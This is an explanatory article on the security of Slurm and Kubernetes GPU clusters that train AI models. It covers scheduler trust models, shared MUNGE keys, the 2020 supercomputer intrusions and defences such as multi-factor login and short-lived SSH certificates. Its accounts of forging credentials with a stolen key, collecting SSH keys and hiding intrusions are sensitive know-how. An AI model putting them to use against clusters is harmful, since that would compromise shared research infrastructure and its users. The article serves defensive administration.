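# Security of Slurm and Kubernetes clusters that run AI workloads

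## How a GPU cluster runs jobs and whom it trusts

A GPU cluster is a group of servers, most with several graphics processors each, connected by a network fast enough for one program to run across many servers. Companies and universities use these clusters to train and serve AI models. Because many people share the machines, software called a scheduler queues their work and decides which machine runs it. The two most common schedulers are Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, and according to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*, it schedules jobs on over 65% of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Kubernetes began at Google as a system for running web services in containers, which package a program with the files it needs.

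A scheduler exists to run other people's code, so an administrator has to secure the cluster by controlling whose requests the scheduler accepts and what a job can access once it runs.

AI companies use both Slurm and Kubernetes. In *System architecture*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls it a common myth that Slurm is for science and Kubernetes is for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI train on Kubernetes, while Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, trains with Slurm and serves its models with Kubernetes. Slurm suits training because a training run has an end, but it makes little sense for a service that has to answer requests day and night.

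### A training job on Slurm

A researcher signs in to a login node, the shared machine where users prepare and submit their work, and writes a short script that states how many nodes the job needs and for how long. The researcher submits the script with the command sbatch, which contacts slurmctld, the central Slurm program. This program places the job in a partition (a queue with its own limits on size, time and permitted users) and allocates compute nodes when the job's turn comes and enough are free. The script then starts on the first of those nodes, according to the *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm and now belongs to NVIDIA.

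The script usually calls the srun command to start the training program on all the nodes together. SchedMD's *Network Configuration Guide* describes the exchange. srun sends slurmctld a request to start a job step, and slurmctld returns a credential. srun forwards the credential and a description of the tasks to slurmd, the Slurm program on each compute node. slurmd starts a helper process, slurmstepd, which launches the tasks and connects their input and output to srun. When the tasks end, slurmctld uses slurmd to check that every process has exited before it gives the nodes to another job.

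The credential carries a digital signature, so slurmd can act on it without asking slurmctld again, which saves time on a large cluster. But slurmd would also act on a successfully forged credential as if it were real. This is especially dangerous because slurmd runs as root, the Linux administrator account, so that it can start and manage every user's jobs. slurmctld doesn't need root access, and SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* recommends running it under an ordinary account.

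A program called slurmdbd records each job in a MySQL or MariaDB database, which administrators use to produce usage reports. Slurm does not automatically copy code or data to the nodes, so these files must already be on each node's local disk or, more conveniently, on a shared filesystem such as NFS or Lustre that every node can access. On many clusters, that filesystem holds the training data, users' home directories and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training.

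### A training job on Kubernetes

On Kubernetes, the user describes the desired result, and the cluster works to produce it. In the workflow Lockwood describes, the user writes a Python script with Ray, a library for running a program across many machines. The user then fills in a manifest, a text file that names the script and the resources it needs, and sends it to the API server, the front end of the Kubernetes control plane. The API server checks the sender's identity and whether that identity is allowed to make the request, then stores the new object in etcd, the database that Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes as the "backing store for all cluster data".

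An add-on called Kueue holds the job until enough GPUs are free. Another add-on, KubeRay, then creates the pods. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, consists of one or more containers on a single node. The Kubernetes scheduler assigns each unassigned pod to a node. The kubelet, an agent on every node, then has the local container software start the pod's containers.

Kubernetes has no built-in handling of GPUs, so each GPU node also runs a device plugin. *GPU Device Plugins*, by the security vendor SentinelOne, explains that the plugin registers with the kubelet through a socket, a channel on the node, and reports how many healthy GPUs the node has. The scheduler can then match pods to GPUs, and when a pod arrives, the kubelet calls the plugin to set up the device. NVIDIA's GPU operator, a program that manages other software in the cluster, installs the plugin together with the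 drivers. SentinelOne points out that device plugins typically run with privileged access to the host, and that one compromised plugin image can spread to every GPU node.

Kubernetes puts a service account token in the pod with the training code unless an administrator turns this off. The token lets the code call the API server under that account's identity, which most training code doesn't need to do.

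### User numbers and tokens

The two systems differ most in what they accept as proof of identity.

Linux and Slurm identify each user by a number, the UID. SchedMD requires each user to have the same UID on every machine in the cluster. When a researcher runs sbatch, the command sends slurmctld a credential for the researcher's UID rather than a password. A service on the login node, MUNGE on most clusters, creates the credential using a secret key that every machine in the cluster shares. slurmctld can verify that the message came from a holder of the key, but it has no independent way to check that the UID is correct.

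Slurm therefore trusts users because it trusts the machines they work from. Anyone with root on a machine that holds the key can read it. SchedMD gives the example of users who have root access on the workstations from which they submit jobs, and who could take the key and "run jobs as root on the cluster". Since version 23.11, Slurm has offered its own replacement for MUNGE, auth/slurm, but this also relies on a key that all hosts share, according to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*. In a February 2026 security notice, SchedMD wrote that most Slurm installations explicitly trust MUNGE as the source of authentication.

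Each Kubernetes request carries proof of the sender's identity. Every API call from a node or pod goes to the API server, in a pattern that Kubernetes' *Communication between Nodes and the Control Plane* calls "hub-and-spoke". A kubelet normally presents a certificate, and a pod presents its service account token. People use either a certificate or a token from an outside login service, because Kubernetes keeps no accounts for human users. According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, the API server accepts any valid certificate signed by the cluster's certificate authority and reads the username from it. Role-based access control (RBAC) then usually determines what the sender may do.

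Anyone who holds a stolen credential of this kind can use it. Service account tokens work from outside the cluster as well as inside, unless the network blocks the connection. Kubernetes 1.36 also cannot revoke certificates, so a stolen one stays valid until it expires.

An attacker who gains root on one Slurm compute node has the shared key and can pose as any user anywhere in the cluster. On Kubernetes, the same attacker gets the kubelet's certificate and the tokens of the pods running on that node, and the damage depends on what those credentials permit. A single compromised node therefore does less damage on Kubernetes, provided that nobody has given those pods more rights than they need. But an attacker on Kubernetes may not need root, since code inside a pod can usually read the pod's own token.

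### Slurm inside Kubernetes, and what sits on top

Many AI clusters run both systems, partly because each suits different work and partly out of habit. According to SchedMD's *Kubernetes Operator for Slurm Clusters*, Kubernetes was built for work that runs indefinitely on a single node under loose policy, and Slurm for work of limited length that needs many nodes at once under strict policy. NVIDIA notes that most organisations with large training clusters have years of job scripts and usage policies written for Slurm, while Kubernetes has become the standard way to manage the GPU machines underneath. Even for training, Kubernetes can have an advantage when a node fails. Lockwood observes that a typical Slurm training job then crashes as a whole, whereas Ray on Kubernetes can restart the lost part on a spare node.

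*CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) describes two ways that SchedMD's Slinky project combines Slurm and Kubernetes. The Slurm Operator runs an entire Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes. Each Slurm compute node is a pod running slurmd, users sign in to login pods over SSH, and Kubernetes does not schedule their jobs. With the Slurm Bridge, users submit ordinary Kubernetes pods, Slurm assigns them to nodes, and the kubelet launches them. NVIDIA runs the Slurm Operator on clusters of more than 8,000 GPUs. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out GPUs), has sold its own version, SUNK, since October 2023. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that CoreWeave has since stopped offering Slurm on bare machines. Its competitor Nebius has an open-source equivalent called Soperator.

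An administrator who runs Slurm inside Kubernetes must protect both Slurm's shared key and the Kubernetes permissions that control access to it. Slinky, which runs Slurm this way, uses auth/slurm, so Slurm still relies on a shared key to authenticate every user, and that key is now inside pods. Anyone with Kubernetes permission to open a shell in the slurmctld pod can read it. A mistake in Kubernetes permissions can therefore give an attacker control of the Slurm cluster, even if every Slurm setting is correct.

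Many researchers never deal with either scheduler directly. JupyterHub gives each user a notebook, a web page for writing and running code, and can start it as a pod or as a Slurm job. Kubeflow is a collection of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes with a web dashboard for notebooks and training jobs. Universities often put a portal such as Open OnDemand in front of Slurm so users can manage files and submit jobs from a browser. Programs can also submit jobs through Slurm's own web interface, slurmrestd, or through Ray's. All of these interfaces let users run code on the cluster, so anyone who can use one without signing in doesn't need to break into the scheduler behind it.

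### What attackers want and where they start

The most obvious target is computing time, which an attacker can turn into money by mining cryptocurrency. Another is data, which on a training cluster may include medical records or licensed text. Model weights are a target specific to AI. They are ordinary files, and a thief who copies them gets the product of a training run without paying for it. Attackers also want credentials, which give access to cloud accounts, code repositories and other clusters.

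There is good evidence that attackers steal computing time and credentials. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found signs of possible service account token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. After React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, became public in December 2025, attackers used it to run code inside pods. They installed cryptocurrency mining software and stole cloud credentials and database passwords. This evidence covers Kubernetes in general, not just GPU clusters.

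How much an attacker must still do depends on the starting position, and four positions recur throughout the subject.

An outsider has no account and can reach only what the cluster exposes to the internet. This includes a login node, perhaps a job-submission page and, on poorly secured clusters, the API server. An outsider with a stolen password or token has the same access as a user.

An ordinary user can already run code on the cluster with their own permissions. A curious student and someone who has stolen a student's password have the same access, because the scheduler cannot distinguish between them. An attacker who takes over a program inside a pod has similar access, with the pod's service account as their identity.

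Root access on a node gives full control of that one machine, including the files of every job on it and any keys or tokens it stores.

A neighbouring tenant is another customer of the same provider, or another team on the same cluster, and may well have legitimate root access on rented machines. The provider has to confine that access to those machines. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that providers often failed to do so. Between April and July 2026, their team at SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers using publicly known flaws. On some clusters, they could see information about other customers or read those customers' data. In one case, a chain of weaknesses let them run code across the tenant boundary, which they demonstrated between two tenants of their own. The providers have since fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that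 a fix was on its way to customers.

The table lists the main components, with Slurm's default port numbers.

| Component | Who must be able to reach it | What its loss gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login node | Users, over SSH | Passwords and keys that users type or store there; with root, the shared Slurm key |
| slurmctld (port 6817) | Login nodes, compute nodes | The job queue, and the means to start jobs as any user |
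| slurmd (port 6818) | slurmctld, other compute nodes, machines where users call srun | Root on that node, and the shared key |
| slurmdbd (port 6819) and its database (port 3306) | slurmctld and users' reporting commands; for the database, slurmdbd alone | Job history, and the accounts and limits that govern use |
| Shared Slurm key | The authentication service on each Slurm machine, never a user | The identity of every user, root included |
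| Shared filesystem | Login nodes and compute nodes | Training data, checkpoints, home directories |
| Kubernetes API server | Administrators, users who submit work, kubelets, pods that need it | Control of the whole cluster |
| etcd | The API server alone | All cluster data, stored secrets included; with write access, the whole cluster |
| kubelet | The API server | The pods on that node, with their data and tokens |
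| GPU device plugin | The kubelet on the same node | Usually root on that node; through a tampered image, on every GPU node |

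## Controlling logins after the 2020 supercomputer intrusions

In the first half of 2020, intruders used stolen credentials to enter supercomputing centres across Europe through their login nodes, and then gained root access at several of them. The machines served general science rather than AI, but users of Slurm clusters for AI usually also log in through SSH, the standard program for opening a session on a remote Linux machine.

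### From January to May 2020

The earliest known attack dates from 9 January. According to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*, administrators of NEMO, a research cluster in Freiburg, thought that attackers began that day with a stolen user account and then obtained root. The Cyber Post reports seven detected attacks in total.

Four months later, on Monday 11 May, the administrators of ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, cut off access after attackers exploited its login nodes. Running and queued jobs continued, but nobody could log in or submit new ones. The same day, five systems in the German state of Baden-Württemberg became unavailable, including the new Hawk supercomputer in Stuttgart, according to bwHPC's *IT security incident*. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich (LRZ) and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre closed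 their machines to users on Thursday, and the Swiss national centre, CSCS, announced its closure on Saturday. The attacks also hit NEMO and Dresden's Taurus. Some universities found traces of the attacks on ordinary Linux servers too. TU Kaiserslautern's *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020) lists two terminal servers and a code repository among the systems the university shut down along with its cluster.

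ARCHER reopened after ten days. LRZ's main supercomputer returned to full use on 16 June and its Linux cluster on 1 July, according to *IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen*, the Bavarian government's answer to parliamentary questions from Adjei (2020). The magnitUDE cluster resumed restricted operation only in September, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *IT security*.

### What the attackers left on the machines

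Robert Helling, a physicist in Munich, searched a university server there for traces of the intrusions and found two hidden files in a system directory for fonts. *High Performance Hackers* (Helling, 2020) describes the first as a setuid program, which Linux runs with the rights of the file's owner, no matter who starts it. Root owned the file and the program only opened a root shell, so an attacker who came back through any ordinary account could become root at once. The second file was a log cleaner that could delete or overwrite entries in 16 log files, including the login records and the audit log.

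Both programs scrambled their stored text so that a simple search for readable words would not find it. Helling still considered them unsophisticated, because an amateur with a decompiler could work out what they did. The files were dated April 2018, which would mean the attackers had been on the server for two years. But anyone with root access can change a file's date, and Helling, as an ordinary user, could not check the backups.

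On 15 May, the incident response team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, published details of two incidents. In one, attackers installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. They used some machines as miners and others as proxies, and at one or more sites they ran the miner only at night, according to Duo's *Supercomputer Sites Still Struggling After Attacks*. The other incident involved the setuid program and the log cleaner. EGI's team left open whether the two incidents were connected. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) gives two reasons to think they were. Attackers in both cases logged in from the same compromised machine at a university in Kraków, and the mining server shared a certificate with a Chinese machine linked to both incidents.

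Most press accounts traced the stolen credentials to Canada, China and Poland. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reports that they appeared to come from university staff in those countries. The technical evidence supports only the claim that attackers used compromised servers there, which does not establish where the attackers were. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said there was no evidence that the attacks came from China.

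### Why one stolen key opened many centres

SSH lets a user sign in with a pair of matching keys instead of a password. The user copies the public key to each cluster and keeps the private key file on the machine they connect from. The program that creates the pair asks for a passphrase to encrypt the private key, but it accepts an empty one. Anyone who copies an unencrypted private key can use it straight away.

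James Davenport, a computer scientist, led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster was among those broken into. His paper *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the habits and files that helped the attackers. Researchers in the UK start on their university's cluster and work up to regional and national machines. Heavy users and their research students have accounts on as many machines as they can. Typing a password for every file transfer between machines is tedious, so they use keys, and some keep a private key on one cluster that gives access to another.

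An attacker who entered a cluster with one stolen key and gained root there could collect any private keys in users' home directories. Two SSH files showed where those keys might work. The known_hosts file lists the systems that a user has connected to, and the config file can hold the host name, user name and key for each remote system, as well as the route through an intermediate machine. The attacker could then repeat the process at the next centre.

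A centre holds only the public key, so it cannot tell whether the private key has a passphrase or even which machine it is on. The Bavarian government similarly pointed out that the centres do not control the computers from which users connect. According to Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*, LRZ attributed its own intrusion to attackers who had compromised accounts on outside systems where the private keys had empty passphrases, and who then used a software flaw to obtain administrator rights after an ordinary login.

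A passphrase protects a key file that an attacker has copied, but it helps much less if the attacker has altered the SSH program on a shared machine, because the user then types the passphrase into the altered program. EGI's team reported that some but not all victims had found altered SSH programs, and it could not fully explain how the attackers had obtained the credentials.

Unprotected keys remained a problem after 2020. CERN's *Incident Report* (2024) describes a site where intruders used such keys, some belonging to administrators, to take control of the whole infrastructure.

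### The disputed motive and the unknown route to root

EGI said in its advisory that a malicious group was targeting academic data centres "for CPU mining purposes". Several people close to the intrusions doubted that mining explained all of them. A University of Edinburgh spokesman called reports of mining at ARCHER incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Kranzlmüller said that mining was an unproven hypothesis and that LRZ's staff would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. He also doubted that the attackers wanted coronavirus research, because LRZ had no major coronavirus projects when the attacks began. Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage.

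EGI (2020) wrote on 20 May that mining malware had affected the targets "in some instances", and the evidence probably supports no stronger claim. Contact with a mining server is good evidence of mining at the sites where investigators found it, but it doesn't explain why attackers installed only a backdoor at others. The theory that mining was camouflage would explain the difference, though Davenport offers no direct evidence of another purpose. In August 2020, the Bavarian government still did not know who the attackers were or what their motive was.

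How the attackers gained root access is even less certain. Press reports, citing Cado Security co-founder Chris Doman, named CVE-2019-15666, a flaw in the Linux kernel. But the only support for this in Cado Security's post is a comment from an anonymous user on the technology forum Slashdot, who wrote that the attackers were "possibly" using that flaw. Davenport said in June 2026 that the unclassified community still did not know what the exploit was, and that it seemed to have been a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix existed at the time. Davenport was directly involved in the response and was speaking six years later, so the attribution to CVE-2019-15666 looks like a guess that others repeated as fact.

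Bath therefore had to reopen its cluster without knowing whether an update had fixed the vulnerability. Better login controls would have kept out many of the attackers, but they don't stop a signed-in user from exploiting a flaw. Administrators still close clusters because of such flaws. Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability* records that administrators in Heidelberg temporarily disabled every login node of the Helix cluster on 30 April 2026.

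### Kobalos and the Tianjin claim

In January 2021, the security company ESET published *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021), which analyzes a different piece of malware found on supercomputers. Kobalos is a backdoor that lets attackers access files and open sessions on an infected machine. In the form ESET saw most often, it sat inside the SSH server program and activated when a connection came from a particular port. On most infected systems, the attackers had also replaced the SSH client, the program users run to connect to other machines, with a version that recorded user names and passwords. The attackers could use these to infect more servers.

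ESET could not link Kobalos to the 2020 mining attacks. CERN's security team and others who worked on the cases told the company that Kobalos was in use before the other incidents, and that the malware and techniques were different. Administrators of the infected machines found no malware other than Kobalos and the credential stealer. Besides supercomputers, the victims included a large Asian internet provider and a North American security vendor. ESET never learned what the attackers wanted. Its findings show that even a careful user with a strong passphrase or password can have it stolen on someone else's compromised machine.

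A much larger theft may have taken place in China, but the claim is unverified. In April 2026, CNN reported that an account called FlamingChina was offering to sell more than 10 petabytes of data, allegedly from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which has over 6,000 clients. According to Yee, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a person claiming to be the attacker told a researcher that they had entered through a compromised VPN domain and extracted the data over about six months. (A VPN is an encrypted connection that places an outside user on an organisation's internal network.) Experts who reviewed samples thought they looked genuine, but CNN could not confirm the data's origin or the attacker's account. If the claimed volume and duration are right, data left the centre at an average of more than 600 megabytes a second. The attacker reportedly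 spread the transfers over many servers, which would have made them harder to notice.

### New keys and a second factor

In May 2020, most of the affected centres began by replacing credentials. ARCHER's administrators cancelled all passwords and keys, and required users to sign in with both a new password and a key protected by a passphrase. LRZ also planned to admit users only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., so staff could monitor them more closely. At HZDR, a research centre in Dresden, administrators deleted every user's SSH keys from the central systems, including GitLab, where researchers store code (HZDR, *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*, 2020).

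Centres disagreed about which login credential to ban. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) reopened in mid-June without SSH keys, while GWDG's *Information* (2020) announced that the Göttingen computing centre would accept only keys. Each ban blocks only one kind of stolen credential, and attackers can get both kinds. Keys are easy to copy from a disk, and an altered SSH program can record passwords as users type them.

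A second factor removes most of this dilemma. It is usually a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds in an app on the user's phone, and the University of Cambridge's *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)* requires it in addition to a password or SSH key. No other measure available to a centre would have stopped as much in 2020, because attackers could not have signed in at the next centre with only a private key copied from a home directory. ESET concluded that a second factor could have limited the spread of Kobalos. A second factor would not have removed an attacker who already had root on a login node, and such an attacker could also have misused the sessions of users who signed in there.

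The inconvenience to users depends on how often they must enter a code. KIT introduced codes in August 2020 and asks for one at most once an hour (KIT, 2020). At RWTH Aachen, users who sign in with a key need a code only once every ten hours (Cramer, 2024, *Access to CLAIX and Using multi-factor Authentication*). The longer interval is more convenient, but someone who steals a user's key may have longer to log in without a code. A centre can reduce that risk by exempting only logins from the address where the user last entered a code.

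During the ban on keys at KIT, scientists could no longer connect the clusters to their automated workflows, which can't enter a code from a phone. KIT described this as a severe restriction. It then created two kinds of key, both of which users register through a web portal. A key for interactive use can run any command but requires a code. A "command key" requires no code but can run only a single command, which the operations team must approve first. The damage a thief could do with a stolen command key depends on that command. If the command copies results from a fixed directory, the thief could get those results. If it submits any script it receives, the thief could run jobs on the cluster.

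### Short-lived certificates

An ordinary SSH key works until somebody removes it. An SSH certificate is a public key signed by a trusted authority, with an expiry date. GÉANT, which runs Europe's research network, describes how a centre can issue one after a user signs in through an online identity service. The authority checks the user's identity and rights, then signs a certificate that contains the user's identifier. The login node verifies the signature and expiry date without needing a stored copy of the user's public key, then maps the identifier to a local account.

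CSCS, one of the centres that closed in 2020, presented a service for signing SSH keys to its users in December 2022, together with a second authentication factor (CSCS, 2022). It no longer accepts passwords over SSH or keys that it hasn't signed (CSCS, *Using SSH*). A draft of its documentation, *Multi Factor Authentification*, gives signed keys a lifetime of 24 hours and sets a limit of five a day. The lifetime is also 24 hours for Finland's Roihu supercomputer (CSC, *SSH keys*), while certificates from Austria's ASC last one working day (ASC, *SSH via step SSH*).

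In 2020, certificates that expired within a day would have made old keys in home directories useless to a thief, so the centre would not have needed to know how carefully each user stored a private key. But a thief who stole a key and a valid certificate together could have used them until the certificate expired, and an automated search of a home directory takes far less than a day. A passphrase on the key therefore still matters while the certificate is valid.

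Users have to sign in again each day and often install an extra program. Those with accounts at several centres may need more than one such program, and ASC warns that its setup could disrupt an existing configuration for another site. Jobs already in the queue don't depend on the certificate and continue after it expires. A script that connects every night would fail, so it needs a separate credential such as KIT's command key. A centre can also issue a longer-lived certificate for this purpose, since OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, can restrict a certificate to one command and to named addresses.

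### Bastion hosts and VPNs

A bastion host is a closely guarded machine through which all outside connections must pass before they reach the login nodes. A VPN can serve a similar purpose. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions*, which the university adopted after the 2020 incident, allow SSH connections only from the campus network, so users elsewhere must connect to the VPN first.

A bastion helps when it requires a second factor, because administrators can then enforce that rule in one place for every cluster behind it. One that accepted the same unprotected keys would have helped little in 2020, because users' config files could contain the route through it. The bastion also keeps its own record of connections. The log cleaner that Helling found worked on the logs of the machine where it ran, so attackers would also have had to break into the bastion to hide their logins. The alleged route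 into the Tianjin centre, if true, shows the risk of a VPN with a weak login.

A bastion adds a step for users, but SSH can perform it automatically once they have configured it. Large file transfers are a bigger problem, because all the data passes through one machine. TU Dresden provides separate nodes for transfers. Automated workflows also need a route through the bastion, which administrators can limit to a known address and a key that can run only one command.

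### Outgoing SSH and agent forwarding

A centre can limit outgoing connections to protect other centres, as well as controlling incoming connections to protect itself. TU Dresden allows SSH from its clusters only to other machines on campus, and says the 2020 intrusion spread through direct SSH access between centres. Bath's team also temporarily blocked outgoing access, one day after it first heard of the attacks.

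Blocking outbound SSH from login nodes would have prevented attackers from moving directly between clusters, though they could still have copied the private keys and used them from elsewhere. The block works best on network equipment outside the cluster, since someone with root on a login node can change its firewall. It also stops researchers from copying files directly between centres or fetching code over SSH. If a workflow depends on this, an administrator can allow connections to specific destinations or move the transfer to a dedicated node.

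The university also advises users to keep no private keys on its clusters except for local use. Agent forwarding lets users connect from a login node to another machine without copying a private key to the node. The keys stay unlocked in an SSH agent, a program on the user's own computer, and the login node sends the agent a request to authenticate each connection. But while the user is connected, anyone with root on the login node can send the same kind of request and sign in elsewhere as that user.

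LRZ and Davenport blamed poorly protected keys for the spread in 2020, so banning SSH agent forwarding alone would probably have stopped little of it. A ban matters more once users have removed their keys from the clusters, because an attacker with root may then look for forwarded agents instead. Administrators can switch forwarding off on the login nodes with little disruption to most users, who can still reach another machine through the login node with SSH's ProxyJump option. The login node then relays encrypted traffic and has no access to the agent. Unattended scripts shouldn't rely on a forwarded agent anyway, since it disappears when the user disconnects.

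## Protecting the keys behind Slurm and other batch schedulers

After a user signs in, Slurm relies on MUNGE or a similar service to report their UID correctly and doesn't check their password or SSH key. Anyone who steals that service's secret key can therefore bypass every login control.

### How MUNGE makes and checks a credential

A background program called munged runs on every machine in the cluster, and every copy uses the same secret key. When a command such as sbatch needs to prove who is running it, it asks the local munged for a credential, a short piece of sealed text. According to the MUNGE manual, munged itself determines the user and group IDs (UID and GID), so an ordinary user can't claim someone else's. It also records the time. MUNGE's 2005 description of the format also lists the address of the machine that made the credential, its lifetime, the UID and GID allowed to open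 it, and a payload of any data the calling program wants to send.

munged uses the key to protect the credential in two ways. It computes a message authentication code, a value that depends on both the key and the contents, so any later change to the contents makes the code wrong. It also encrypts the contents so that nobody without the key can read them.

Suppose that a researcher with UID 1001 submits a job to a cluster of 1,000 compute nodes.

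1. At 10:00:00, the researcher runs sbatch on the login node. munged finds that UID 1001 is running the command and seals that number into a credential, together with the time and a lifetime of five minutes, the default.
2. sbatch sends the credential to slurmctld with the job. slurmctld passes it to the munged on its own machine.
3. That munged uses its copy of the key to check the authentication code. If someone had changed 1001 to 0 on the way, the code would not match.
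4. It checks that slurmctld's account may open the credential, and that the time is no later than 10:05:00.
5. It checks whether it has opened this credential before. If so, someone may have copied the credential and sent it again, which is known as a replay.
6. munged returns UID 1001, and slurmctld queues the job for that user.

The replay check works only within a single machine, because each munged records only the credentials it has opened. A copied credential could therefore pass the check on a different machine until 10:05:00.

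### Why one copy of the key is enough

MUNGE uses the same key to make and check credentials. Each of the 1,000 compute nodes needs the key to check credentials, so each can also make them.

An attacker with root on one node can copy the MUNGE key and create a credential for UID 1001, or for UID 0, which is root, with the current time and any machine address. The munged that receives the forgery will accept it because its authentication code is correct, its time is recent and it hasn't been used before. The five-minute lifetime doesn't stop the attacker, who can keep making new credentials for as long as the cluster uses that key.

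A public-key signature would limit this risk, because a compute node could check a credential without being able to make one. With a shared key, the risk grows with the size of the cluster. If each node independently had a one in 1,000 chance of an attacker gaining root in a given year, a cluster of 1,000 nodes would have about a 63% chance of this happening on at least one of them. Login nodes, where most users run commands, usually hold the key too.

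### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

File permissions stop ordinary users from reading the key, but every user must be able to send requests to munged, which holds the key in memory. On 10 February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw that let a local user extract part of it. A malformed message could overflow a buffer in munged and leak the subkey it uses for authentication codes (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). The user could then forge credentials for any user. Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO found the flaw during an audit. It affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixed it.

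Dunlap knew of no attacks that used the flaw. But EGI SVG (2026), the vulnerability group of the EGI federation, rated the flaw critical because somebody had developed a working demonstration. The group warned member sites that they could be suspended if they failed to act.

Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm software at NVIDIA, told sites to treat CVE-2026-25506, a flaw in MUNGE, as a "local-root exploit", which lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine become root there (Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*). Most local-root exploits give an attacker only one machine. A forged MUNGE credential could do more damage because Slurm accepts the UID in the credential, and slurmd has root access on every compute node.

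Wickberg asked sites to fix the flaw by installing the new package and restarting munged on every node. Administrators at several universities replied that they had done so on running clusters without harming jobs.

Advice differed on whether to replace the key as well. Wickberg recommended against it for sites that patched promptly, because there was no safe way to change the key on a running cluster. Dunlap and OSG (2026), a consortium that connects research computing sites in the United States, advised sites to generate new keys in a maintenance window after patching. Their advice is safer, because a key that someone has already copied still works after the update. The flaw was also many years old, and prompt patching protects only against people who learned of it from the announcement. A site with no sign of an intrusion can reasonably wait for its next planned maintenance. The case for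 acting sooner is stronger if an untrusted person has had an account on the cluster.

### Slurm's built-in replacement

The flaw did not affect clusters that used auth/slurm instead of MUNGE. EGI SVG listed switching to auth/slurm as a possible mitigation, but only for clusters with no active jobs. Wickberg advised against switching in response to the flaw.

Slurm's background programs keep the authentication type they had when they started, but a user's command reads the current setting each time it runs. If an administrator changes the setting during a job, the job's next srun command may send a credential that slurmctld cannot check. SchedMD therefore tells administrators to let all jobs finish and stop every Slurm program before making the change.

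Like MUNGE, auth/slurm relies on a shared key, so it is no better at containing an attacker who has root on a compute node. Its code is now part of Slurm, which has security flaws, including those published in September 2026.

The main advantage of auth/slurm is that administrators can replace its key more easily. Since version 24.05, Slurm can read a file named slurm.jwks that holds several keys, each with an identifier and an optional expiry date. An administrator can add a new key while the old one still works, then remove the old one. This alone is a good reason to choose auth/slurm for a new cluster. An existing cluster can switch at its next full shutdown.

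### Tokens for the REST service

A program that submits jobs through slurmrestd usually identifies its user with a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is signed text that contains a user name and an expiry time.

According to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, "The power to create JWTs is the power of root on a cluster." Root and SlurmUser, the account that runs slurmctld, can issue a token for anyone. Ordinary users can issue tokens for themselves unless an administrator sets disable_token_creation. A token lasts 1,800 seconds by default, but the command that creates it can set a different lifetime.

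Only slurmctld and slurmdbd accept these tokens, so only the machines that run them need the signing key. On the example cluster, an attacker with root access to a compute node would get the MUNGE key but not the signing key.

A site can instead have an outside login service, such as Keycloak, sign the tokens. Slurm then needs only the service's public key, which an attacker can't use to forge tokens. But whoever controls the login service can issue a token for any user, and so can anyone who adds their own public key to Slurm's list of trusted keys.

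SchedMD's *REST API Details* warns that slurmrestd uses unencrypted HTTP and has no protection against replays. Anyone who can read the traffic can therefore copy a token and use it until it expires. SchedMD recommends short-lived tokens and a proxy that encrypts connections from outside the cluster. Some proxies also check users' logins and then act for them with a single SlurmUser token. Slurm accepts whatever user name such a proxy supplies, so an attacker who takes over the proxy can act as any user.

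Automation can expose powerful tokens outside the cluster. AWS's *Slurm REST API* describes a setup in which a scheduled task creates a new token for root every 30 minutes and saves it in a cloud parameter store. Anyone who can read that entry has root's access to the API, even without an account on the cluster.

A leaked signing key is hard to notice because tokens forged with it are valid and cause no login errors. The forger can also choose any expiry time. The best evidence is probably in slurmctld's log, which has recorded the creation of every token since version 20.11.5, according to SchedMD's *JWT token questions* (2021). If Slurm issues all of a site's tokens, an API request from a user with no matching log entry suggests someone made a token elsewhere. A site that signs tokens with another program needs to compare requests with that program's log instead.

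| Key | Where it must be | What a thief can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUNGE key | Every Slurm machine, including those where users submit jobs | Pose as any user to Slurm and to other services that trust MUNGE |
| auth/slurm key | Every Slurm machine, including login nodes | Pose as any user to Slurm |
| JWT signing key | The machines that run slurmctld and slurmdbd | Issue tokens for any user, accepted by slurmctld and slurmdbd |
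| Private key of an outside login service | That service only | Issue tokens for any user, accepted by slurmctld and slurmdbd |

### Privileges in the accounting database

Slurm also gives some users special privileges, which it records in the accounting database. An ordinary user has none. SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three higher levels:

- A Coordinator manages one account, such as a research group's. They can add users to it, change those users' limits and cancel their jobs, but can't raise a limit above that of the parent account.
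- An Operator (unrelated to a Kubernetes operator) can change any user or account in the database and appoint other Operators. They can also reserve nodes and view information hidden from ordinary users.
- An Administrator has the same powers over the database, and can also change anything in slurmctld as if they were root.

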